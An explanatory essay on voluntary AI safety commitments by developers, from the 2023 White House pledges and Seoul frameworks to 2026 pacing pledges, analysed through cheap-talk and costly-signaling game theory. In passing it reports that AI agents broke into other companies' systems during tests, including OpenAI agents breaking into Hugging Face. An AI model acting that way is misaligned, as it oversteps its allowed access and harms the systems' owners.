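# How observers interpret voluntary AI safety commitments that lack enforcement

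## What AI developers have promised, and who reads the promises

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a company's public statement that it will or will not do something, where no law requires this of it. Since 2023 the largest AI developers have made such commitments to two American presidents, to the governments behind a summit in Seoul, and to the public. They have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, publish the test results and, in extreme cases, withhold a model. Most of these promises lack enforcement, meaning that no outside party has the power to detect a breach and impose a penalty for it. A senator weighing a bill or an engineer weighing a job offer must still judge how far to trust a company's promises.

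### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In shortened form, they undertook to:

1. test models by internal and external red-teaming, which means deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, with attention to biological, chemical and cyber risks and to a model's capacity to copy itself;
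2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow whoever holds them to run it;
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. develop watermarks or similar means of recognising AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on the capabilities, limitations and proper uses of significant new models;
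7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed in September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

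Some of the commitments are worded much more precisely than others. Under the seventh, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". A firm could cite almost any budget line or reporting structure as proof, and a critic could dismiss the same evidence. The third includes "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it", which someone with a staff list and a permissions log could check quickly. Outsiders have neither document, so they cannot necessarily verify even a precise clause. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions to score the signatories. For the seventh, they asked whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, but they still had to decide what "empower" means. They also point out that the companies never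 agreed to publish evidence of what they had done, except under the sixth commitment.

The two versions of the commitments also differ in scope. Where the July text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company whose next model was weaker than GPT-4 would have promised little about it. The September version, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), sets the threshold at the signatory's own best model instead, so it also covers releases from companies well behind the leaders. It also qualifies two promises. Companies would share information "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations", and would give attention to the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

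The administration called the commitments a bridge to government action, and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The text does not provide for a monitor or for penalties if a company breaks them.

### Seoul and the companies' own frameworks

The second set of promises dates from May 2024, when the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. ("Frontier" models are general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable existing ones.) The sixteen included most of the large American developers, as well as Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, Zhipu of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

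Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in full in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, sets out what a framework should contain. The company names thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explains how it will keep risks below them and what it will do if a model reaches one. Signatories also commit, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold. None of the White House commitments goes this far. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and judges whether its own mitigations suffice. It may also withhold details from the public if disclosing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets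 to a degree out of proportion to the benefit.

Some companies had begun to publish frameworks of this kind before Seoul. These frameworks usually consist of if-then commitments, an idea that Karnofsky helped to develop. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) defines them as commitments to have risk mitigations Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay deployment or development if the developer needs time to put them there.

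Karnofsky's worked example starts with a "tripwire" capability, the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. If a model has this capability, the developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor store the model until it can. A sceptic who thinks the capability is decades away can accept this commitment, because it requires little more than running tests until the tripwire is near. Someone who expects the capability next year can accept it too, which Karnofsky counts among its attractions.

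The frameworks he examined in 2024 followed the form to different degrees. OpenAI graded models from low to critical in four categories of risk and would deploy only those that scored medium or below after mitigation. Anthropic tied stricter security and misuse protections to rising "AI safety levels" and committed to pausing if it could not meet them. Google DeepMind named critical capability levels but would decide case by case which safeguards to apply at each level. If a model's capabilities outpaced its safeguards, the company would put development or deployment on hold "or implement additional protocols", so it could keep its commitment without pausing either.

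The "if" half leaves room for judgement as well. Ideally, a developer would test Karnofsky's tripwire by giving novices a model and a laboratory and seeing whether they could make the weapon, but nobody can do this responsibly. Developers mostly ran much simpler tests, such as checking whether the model could answer questions about biology and chemistry. A model that fails these tests would presumably fail the real task, but one that passes may have memorised similar questions, so somebody at the company has to decide whether the tripwire is close. Outside readers of an if-then commitment are therefore relying on both the developer's tests and its interpretation of the results.

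In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed twelve companies' frameworks and concluded that vague commitments make it hard to predict a company's decisions or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. The leading developers have since published fuller versions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), even these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

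### The Joint Commitment of 2026

On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems during tests, President Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google's parent Alphabet, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (now SpaceXAI) and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*, in Tom's Hardware, summarises the commitment's four points. Each company is to run robust internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model acts as its developers intend) and ensure that the models do not hack into systems. An internal team is to check that the controls work and that any faults are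 fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator is to assess the same thing. An independent committee of the board is to receive both sets of reports and oversee the repairs.

Compared with the Seoul text, the Joint Commitment is a promise about management. None of its four points sets a threshold of danger or mentions withholding a model. But its promises of an external auditor and a board committee are more specific than anything in the 2023 White House list, and outsiders can at least check whether a company has appointed them. It is harder to establish whether the controls are "robust". The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), which broadly welcomes the agreement, asks which agency or document would settle that question, and notes that companies choose their own auditor, who needs no government licence.

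The agreement carries no penalty. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that the White House had announced no mechanism to uphold it; the phrase "morally binding" is Trump's. Federal consumer-protection law may still give the government some power over a company that misdescribes its own conduct. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could eventually be written into law. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that others attended the meeting but did not sign, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Both companies had signed the 2023 and 2024 commitments, so observers also have to interpret their absence from the 2026 list.

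### Promises, forecasts and policies

These documents use similar wording for promises in the strict sense, forecasts and policies. If a company promises to publish a safety report and doesn't, the people it made the promise to have grounds for complaint. They have no such grounds if the company only said it expected to double its safety staff and then didn't. It was mistaken, perhaps carelessly, but it didn't break a promise. A policy is a rule that the company follows but may rewrite. Acting against the current version is a breach, but issuing a new version usually isn't.

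The 2023 text contains plain promises ("commit to") and a statement of how long companies "intend" them to last, which is closer to a forecast. Anthropic's framework is a policy in practice as well as in name. METR's *Published company policies* lists versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy from 1.0, in September 2023, to 3.4. The Seoul text is harder to classify. The undertaking in paragraph IV not to develop or deploy an intolerably risky model has the form of a promise, but the preamble states that the signatories' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", may evolve, provided that they publish their reasons. Read literally, this allows a company to relax its strictest rule, explain why, and remain within what it signed. Somebody who had relied on the old rule would still have a fair case for saying that the company had gone back on its word.

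There is a reasonable argument for letting developers revise their commitments. Methods for testing models change quickly, and a threshold drafted in 2023 may measure the wrong thing three years later. But the same freedom lets a company revise a rule because it is expensive to follow, and the reasons it publishes may read much the same as those of a company that has learned something.

### Who reads the commitments

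An observer is anyone who reads a commitment and bases a decision on it. Legislators decide whether and how soon to write binding rules. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden called the first commitments "a promising step" and added that new laws and oversight would still be necessary. The 2026 agreement was made while Congress was at an impasse and the president opposed federal legislation, and Duball describes it as a stopgap. Before legislators act, voters decide whether to press for regulation and whom to elect.

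Customers choose which developer's products to buy and how much sensitive work to give them. Investors put a price on the company and read a safety promise partly as information about future lawsuits. In September 2026, Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Employees decide whether to join, stay or raise an alarm, and unlike voters, they can compare the promise with what happens inside the company. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff's security concerns went unheeded months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

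Rival developers also read these commitments, and perhaps face the hardest decision, because a company that delays a model to add safeguards falls behind if its competitors don't. Karnofsky hopes for a "race to the top" in which developers compete on the strength of their protections. This is more likely if each developer believes the others will keep their pledges.

Whether a promise means anything also depends partly on what these people do when it is broken. The Center for AI Safety's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, written just after the Seoul summit, argued that companies can violate their safety policies without serious repercussions. A reader commented that a company that abandons a public commitment looks untrustworthy to the public, regulators and its own staff, and may expose itself to legal claims. They disagree about how observers would react, and neither offered evidence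 from AI companies.

### What a pledge reveals and what it changes

Three terms from the economics of information help describe the observer's problem. A company's *type* is the hidden disposition that the observer wants to know. In the simplest case there are two types: a committed company, which intends to carry out a promised safeguard even when it becomes expensive, and an opportunist, which will do so only while it is convenient. A *signal* is a statement or act from which the observer can infer something about the company's type. *Follow-through* is whether the company later does what it pledged.

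Suppose ten developers are invited to pledge independent testing of their models, and five sign. A year later, four of the signatories have brought in outside testers, but only one of the other five has. One explanation is that the four had already planned the tests and signed because the pledge required nothing new of them. Signing then showed which developers intended to test, but didn't affect whether they did. Another is that the signatories were no keener than the rest at first, but once they had signed, their staff and customers expected the testing and managers found it awkward to refuse. In that case the pledge led to the testing, and signing was no evidence of how willing a developer had been beforehand. Either explanation, or a mixture of the two, would produce the same counts.

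Wang and colleagues ran into this difficulty with the White House commitments. Earlier signatories tended to score higher, which could mean either that signing changed their behavior or that they would have acted the same way without it. They recommend that companies report what they did about each commitment, for instance six months after signing, so that readers can judge whether the companies did anything they would not have done anyway.

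How much this matters depends on the observer. A customer choosing between two developers only needs to know what the pledge reveals about which company is more likely to test. A government deciding whether to convene another signing ceremony needs to know whether pledging changes what companies do. If it doesn't, the ceremony adds no safety, even if every signatory keeps its word.

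## When a promise that costs nothing still carries information

Economists call a message *cheap talk* when the sender loses nothing by sending it, even if it is false. Many of the AI developers' promises come close. A company can publish a statement in an afternoon, and without enforcement it loses no more by making an insincere statement than a sincere one. Whether an observer can learn anything from such a message depends on what the sender wants the observer to do.

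### A promise that every firm would make

Suppose a regulator oversees ten developers. Six are committed and four are opportunists, but the regulator knows only the proportions. It wants to inspect only the opportunists, but all ten firms would rather avoid inspection.

The regulator now invites the firms to promise independent testing. If only the six committed firms do so at first, the regulator concludes that a firm that promises is committed, and it inspects the other four. Those four realize that they could have avoided inspection by putting one sentence on a website, so next time they promise too. With all ten promising, the regulator puts the chance that any one of them is committed at 60 per cent, the same as before any firm promised. This is called *pooling*. Every type of firm sends the same signal, so the regulator learns nothing from it. The regulator may still treat silence as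 suspicious, which gives each firm another reason to promise.

A promise can't distinguish committed firms from opportunistic ones if both want the same response to it. Suppose instead that the regulator responds to each promise by providing a year of joint testing with government scientists. If committed firms want the help and opportunistic firms would rather not have the scientists there, only committed firms will promise. Observers can then infer that a firm that promises is committed, even though the promise itself is no harder to make than before.

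### When interests partly overlap

The interests of most senders and receivers overlap only in part. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a well-informed sender whose costless message guides a receiver's decision. They found that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the sender can credibly say what range the truth falls in, but not exactly where. When the two sides' interests are closer, the sender can distinguish more ranges, so the receiver can learn more.

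Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its new model is on a scale from 0 to 100, while the regulator knows only that every score is equally likely. The regulator wants safeguards whose strictness equals the danger. The developer wants them ten points laxer. If the regulator believed exact scores, a developer whose model scored 60 would report 50. The regulator would learn to add ten, the developer would lower its reports further, and eventually the regulator could learn nothing from the reported scores.

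A cruder message can still carry information. Suppose the developer says only "low" for a score under 70 or "high" for a score above it. The regulator responds to "low" with a strictness of 35 and to "high" with 85, the middle of each range. A developer with a score of 60 wants a strictness of 50, which is closer to 35 than to 85, so it truthfully says "low". A developer with a score of 90 wants 80, which is closer to 85, so it truthfully says "high". The dividing line is 70 because a developer with that score wants 60, halfway between the two responses.

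If the developer wants safeguards only five points laxer, it can credibly distinguish three ranges, and at one point laxer it can distinguish seven. Once the gap reaches 25 points, every developer would say "low" and the regulator would learn nothing. So a company's coarse rating of its own model, such as "high" on a four-step scale, may be more credible than a precise figure, especially when the rating leads to restrictions that the company would rather avoid.

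### Promises about future conduct

In that example, the developer reports a fact it already knows. A pledge to slow down is about a future action, and whether the developer will want to take that action may depend on who believed the pledge. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) sets out two tests for such statements. A promise is *self-committing* if the sender would want to keep it once the listener believed it. It is *self-signalling* if only a sender who meant it would want the listener to believe it.

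Two payoff tables show how the tests work. Developers A and B each choose whether to slow down or race, and the numbers give each outcome's value to A, then to B.

| Stag hunt | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. If A promises to slow down and B believes it, B slows down too. A then gets 9 by keeping its promise and 8 by breaking it, so the promise is self-committing.

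B still has to be quite sure that A will slow down. If B thinks A will do so with probability *p*, slowing down earns B 9*p* on average, and racing earns it 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*). Slowing down is therefore better only if *p* is above 7/8, or about 88 per cent. This threshold varies a great deal with the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between states to build superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. A promise therefore has to provide less reassurance when a joint race would be worse for the racers.

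Raising a single payoff changes the game. Suppose that racing against a slow rival is worth 10 instead of 8:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 9, 9 | 0, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, 0 | 7, 7 |

Now A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B believed A's promise and slowed down, A would gain by breaking it, so the promise fails the first test. B can work this out and will ignore the promise. Both race and get 7, although both would have preferred 9.

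Robert Aumann argued in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that talk may achieve nothing even in the stag hunt. Suppose developer A has already decided to race. It gets 8 if B slows down and 7 if B races, so it wants B to slow down and will promise to slow down too, just as it would if it meant to keep the promise. Because A wants B to believe the promise whatever A is planning, the promise fails the second test, and B learns nothing about A's plans.

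Farrell and Rabin thought this was a strong argument but suspected that talk would still help the hunters cooperate. If A persuades B, A gets 9 by keeping its promise and only 8 by racing, so A would plan to race only if it expected B to doubt it. The disagreement is largely about when A decides. If A chooses after speaking and can see that B believed it, keeping the promise is its best choice. If A decided beforehand, perhaps by signing contracts for data centres that pay off only at full speed, its promise may just be an attempt to slow B down.

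### Which game the developers are in

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled this choice for two profit-maximising AI firms. Each firm chooses how fast to advance its capability, from a full stop to a maximum speed, while safety research advances at a constant rate below that maximum. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Unless that happens, each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. A firm that intends to race therefore has reason to want its rival to go slowly, so Aumann's objection applies.

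The result depends on the size of the risk. When the risk is low, both firms earn more if they both race than if they both keep pace with safety, so a pledge to keep pace would not be worth keeping even if everybody believed it. When the risk is high, a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never will, so permanent all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate risk, racing and keeping pace with safety are both equilibria, as in the stag hunt.

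In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this middle range, a small difference in payoff is enough to make a firm race. The firm is slightly ahead of a rival that always races. It earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races too, and 0.3396, about 1.5 per cent less, if it first waits for the rival to catch up. Waiting would be the better choice if the rival would start pacing once it caught up. The model includes no messages, but a believable promise would presumably matter most here, because each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

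Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Companies' internal models are often ahead of the ones they have released, so Fudenberg and Koh also examined a version in which each firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed period. At intermediate risk, pacing then lasts only if that period is short enough, because otherwise a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices and responds. In terms of the tables, secrecy raises the reward for racing against a slow rival from 8 towards 10, which turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

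Both tables also assume that the rivals are evenly matched. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) instead models a leader and a laggard. In one of its four cases, "Subversion", the leader finds it rational to pause, but the laggard still does better by racing to close the gap. A promise from the laggard would therefore fail Farrell and Rabin's first test, even if the leader paused.

### The pacing pledges of September 2026

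On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up (Amodei, 2026). He did not propose halting training. His plan has three steps, and Anthropic undertook only one on its own.

That step is to give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's, so they can check whether the company follows its safety practices and report incidents. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) lists what this would include: desks, badges, company computers, direct access to staff, and the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but could not suppress a finding just because it was unfavourable.

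Infobae points out that none of this slows anything down. A slowdown depends on the other two steps, neither of which Anthropic can take alone. In one, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which would require the American government to exempt them from antitrust law. In the other, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei also suggests a "speed limit" on AI systems that build their own successors, which he compares to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column, objects that satellites can count missiles, but nobody can measure from outside how fast an AI system is improving itself. The column also places the essay in the "Subversion" case, because Amodei expects China to keep racing and wants export controls to hold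 it back.

Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators does not depend on what its rivals do. Like the promise to the regulator with ten firms, it might earn a company trust whatever the company intended. But METR would know whether it had received a badge, so a breach would be fairly easy to detect, and letting outsiders in may hurt an opportunist more than a committed company. In November, Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that evaluators had begun work, though the blogger thezvi judged in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies were not granting the full access promised.

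Evaluators could also make later promises between rivals more credible by promptly reporting hidden training runs. This would shorten the time a company can race undetected, which is the period that matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But evaluators cannot make a company stop. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, interviewed in Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026), also wants mandatory repairs and clear channels for reporting failed checks.

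The rivals replied within days. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the general aim of pacing the frontier and matched the specific promise of evaluators with employee-like access, calling it a great idea and adding that "we will do the same" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he also thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect the public from some misuse, but it would also widen the gap between internal and released models, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

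The New Indian Express counts three endorsements in a weekend, including one from the head of Google DeepMind, and notes that none named a rate and that they "cost nothing". That description is fair, because without a rate or a date there is no promised action to which Farrell and Rabin's tests can be applied. A developer that intended to race would also be glad to see the whole industry slow down, and could say so enthusiastically.

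Reece thought the agreement significant because Altman and Amodei agree on so little. Reece has a point, since each company may be unsure whether the other fears a disaster, and publicly admitting that fear could persuade both that they are in a stag hunt. But a company that only wanted its rivals to slow down could say the same thing, so the statements are weak evidence of what any of the three companies will do.

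### Pledges that depend on rivals

A company can do more than express agreement without promising to slow down alone. AI Lab Watch, a website that scores developers on safety, recommends conditional commitments for measures that are costly and ineffective when only one developer takes them. The developer promises to act if assured that all other frontier developers will too, and explains how they could give that assurance. In the stag hunt, this condition protects the developer from slowing down while its rival doesn't, which is the outcome worth 0. Katzke and Futerman argue that if one player can credibly make such a commitment, the other has reason to commit as well.

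A promise to slow down is hard to make credible. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company could promise to slow down if its rival did, wait for the rival to do so, and then race for the payoff of 10. Katzke and Futerman regard a public statement as a relatively weak safeguard against this, because a company that breaks it loses only credibility and social standing. Verification leaves the payoffs unchanged, but a player that cheats can expect its rival to notice and start racing too.

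Two companies can also both keep conditional promises while racing indefinitely, each waiting for the other to begin. To avoid this, the promises need a start date or an event that obliges everyone to act together. Amodei's summary of his plan specifies neither for the coordinated steps. Companies may be vague for legal reasons. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. An observer therefore cannot easily tell a company that doesn't want to coordinate from one whose lawyers have advised against it.

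### A model in which somebody punishes cheats

The pacing pledges carried no penalty for breaking them. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when breaking a pledge is penalized. In their model, two developers race for a large prize over about 100 rounds. A developer that takes safety precautions bears a cost each round and moves at speed 1. One that skips them avoids that cost and, in the main example, moves at speed 1.5, but it may lose everything in a disaster.

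Before the race, the two developers can agree to take precautions. The agreement holds only if both join. If one joins and then skips the precautions, either its partner or an outside institution can punish it by reducing its speed. In the main runs, the speed drops from 1.5 to 0.5. A partner that punishes also loses some speed. A developer that openly declines to join may skip precautions without penalty. Han and colleagues calculated which strategies would spread in a population of 100 developers that tend to copy the successful ones.

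If the chance of disaster from skipping precautions is below about a third, skipping them is better for both developers, and those that openly decline to join a safety agreement prevail. If the chance is above roughly 78 per cent, developers take precautions anyway. Between these levels, they would be better off if both took precautions, but without sanctions they tend to skip them. Agreements help in this middle range. In its lower part, developers that join, keep their word and punish cheats become the most common. Some cheats survive when punishing them slows the punisher as much as the cheat. "Better off" refers only to the developers, since the model leaves out harm to anybody else.

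These results would not hold without the sanctions. The following table uses the model's payoffs to show a developer's average gain per round when its partner is willing to join and keep the agreement. It leaves out punishment and the small cost of joining.

| Chance of disaster | Joins and keeps the agreement | Joins and cheats | Openly declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 51 | 61 | 31 |
| 75% | 51 | 38 | 19 |

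At 60 per cent, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, and cheating gives the highest payoff. At 75 per cent, they are in a stag hunt, and keeping the agreement gives the highest payoff. But at both levels, a developer determined to skip precautions gets about twice as high a payoff by joining as by declining, because its partner takes precautions only under an agreement. This illustrates Aumann's objection that, without a penalty, joining doesn't distinguish careful developers from cheats.

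Han and colleagues describe their scheme as closer to law-enforced regulation than to ordinary voluntary codes. Developers choose whether to join, but once they join they cannot opt out of the penalty. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a violator's public reputation as one possible punishment. That would require observers to find out about the breach and treat the company differently afterwards.

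## What makes a commitment costly, and for whom

Even without the sanctions in Han and colleagues' model, an observer can learn from a commitment if it costs an opportunist more than it costs a committed company.

### When a cost is informative

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) models employers who cannot tell how able an applicant is. It assumes that education does not make workers more productive but is easier for able people. *Signaling* (Georgiadis) reduces the model to two types of worker. The able workers get more education, and employers can infer ability from it because less able workers would not find the extra years worthwhile.

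The same reasoning applies to AI developers. Suppose a company gains an amount *B* if observers believe it is committed. It will send a signal only if the signal costs less than *B*, so the signal separates the two types when:

cost to a committed company < *B* < cost to an opportunist

Six of the ten developers in the regulator example are committed and four are opportunists. Suppose that being believed is worth $30 million to each. Any of them can invite outside testers in for a year, which costs $10 million in staff time. A committed company pays little else, because it has already done the work that the testers check. An opportunist has neglected this work, so the testers' report will cost it another $40 million in repairs and lost business. Inviting the testers therefore leaves a committed company $20 million better off and an opportunist $20 million worse off. Only the six committed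 companies invite them, so the regulator can tell the two types apart.

If the commitment is instead a $20 million gift to university safety research, a committed company pays twice what it paid for the testers. An uncommitted company pays the same $20 million, so all ten companies make the gift and come out $10 million ahead. The regulator learns nothing from it and still puts the chance that any one of them is committed at 60 per cent. If the gift has to be $40 million, no company makes it, and the regulator again learns nothing. No other amount would work either, because whatever one type is willing to pay, the other is too.

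A signal can be perfectly informative and still be wasteful. Autor (2016), in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, points out that the information may be worth less to society than the signal costs. This is a reason to prefer signals that are useful in themselves, such as testing that finds faults.

Signals may stop working when they become easy to produce. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied a large online labour market where employers had treated a well-written application as a sign of quality, partly because it took effort. Language models made such applications easy for everyone to write. Long safety reports may be losing their value in the same way, especially when the company publishing them sells language models. Readers would do better to look for information that an opportunist would have reason to withhold, such as the details of a failed test.

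### Four ways to pay

Spence's applicants bear the cost of their education before anyone hires them, but a sender can also bear a cost later, or only under certain conditions. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a government to make a threat or commitment credible. It can *tie its hands* by creating a cost that it will bear only if it fails to follow through, typically because its own public would punish it, or it can *sink costs*, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. He also noted that the model's reason for ruling out bluffing does not seem to hold in every real case.

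In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) observed that Fearon's two mechanisms differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether its size depends on follow-through. Combining these two differences gives four possible mechanisms.

| | Follow-through makes no difference to the cost | Follow-through reduces or avoids the cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender pays at once** | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
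| **Sender pays later** | Installment costs | Tied hands |

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives examples from AI of all four kinds of costly signal. It defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something by backing down. Strictly, this definition leaves out sunk and installment costs, which the sender incurs even if it keeps its word.

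CSET lists public commitments to test and evaluate models as an example of tying hands, in which a company pays only if it breaks its commitment. Suppose a breach would cost $60 million in lawsuits and lost business. A committed company sees a 10 per cent chance that an emergency will force it to break the commitment, so it expects to lose $6 million by pledging. An opportunist sees an 80 per cent chance that the safeguards will become so expensive that it would rather break the commitment, so it expects to lose $48 million. If being believed is worth $30 million to each company, only the committed one pledges.

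If outsiders would notice only one breach in three, the opportunist's expected penalty is at most $20 million, so it pledges too. If the penalty were much larger, an opportunist that pledged might find it cheaper to keep its word. Observers could then rely on the pledge without knowing whether the company was committed.

Penalties may also weaken over time. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could reassure rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It notes that the gains from breaking a promise may grow until today's penalties look trivial, and that the people in charge, or their aims, may change. Both problems apply to companies. A $60 million penalty might deter a developer this year but not once its next model is worth billions, and a new chief executive may not share the intentions of the one who made the promise.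 A company can also withdraw a commitment itself, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Transformer covered that change under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*.

A company pays a sunk cost up front, for example by building a large testing facility. An opportunist can pay for a building as easily as a committed company can, so the signal separates them only if they gain different amounts from being believed. In an international crisis, a state that cares more about the outcome will spend more on it. Among AI developers, the opportunist may be the one that gains more. Suppose trust is worth $45 million to either company, but the committed one will then spend $15 million on the safeguards it promised. Being believed is worth a net $30 million to the committed company and $45 million to the opportunist, so if the facility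 costs $35 million, only the opportunist will build it. Patell and Guest similarly doubt that costs that only convey information would expose an aggressive state, which might pay them and wait for a better time to act.

Installment costs arise over time. CSET's examples include tools that account for the use of chips in data centres and sustained verification of AI systems. An AI developer that hosts outside evaluators also incurs installment costs, in staff time and disruption, for as long as they stay. Quek distinguishes between installment costs that a sender cannot avoid and those it can stop incurring. The second kind may need some form of tied hands to be credible. A company that announces a five-year programme and ends it after three months may have received credit for all five years while bearing only three months of the costs.

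A company pays reducible costs up front but can offset them later by keeping its commitment. Quek's examples include President Kennedy's evacuation of American families from the Guantanamo base during the Cuban missile crisis, which would have reduced casualties in a war. A developer could likewise build strong security for its model weights before any model needs it. If a later model does need it, keeping the promise will be cheaper because much of the work is already done. CSET also counts investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can understand, as a reducible cost. But if interpretability research also improves a company's products, an opportunistic company can recover the money without keeping any promise.

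Real signals usually combine several of these costs. In Quek's example of a nuclear base abroad, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. The promise to host evaluators combines the expense of setting them up, the continuing demands on staff and the embarrassment of expelling them.

### Quek's experiments

In December 2017 Quek tested how people respond to each kind of cost, using 1,707 American adults recruited online. All of them read about two unnamed countries disputing a piece of territory. Country X threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew. Quek randomly assigned each person to one mechanism and one cost: 0, 2 or 10, on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". The tied-hands group, for example, read that X would pay the cost only if it did not fulfil its threat. Participants then rated how likely X was to fulfil the threat if Z did not withdraw,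 from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

| Mechanism | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs and firmly tied hands made the threat more credible than a costless one, but low levels of either did not. Quek suggests that a small signal may show that the sender is unwilling to send a larger one. The difference in credibility between a costless threat and one with high installment costs was small enough to be due to chance, which Quek takes as a sign that people discount future costs. Only reducible costs raised credibility at both low and high levels.

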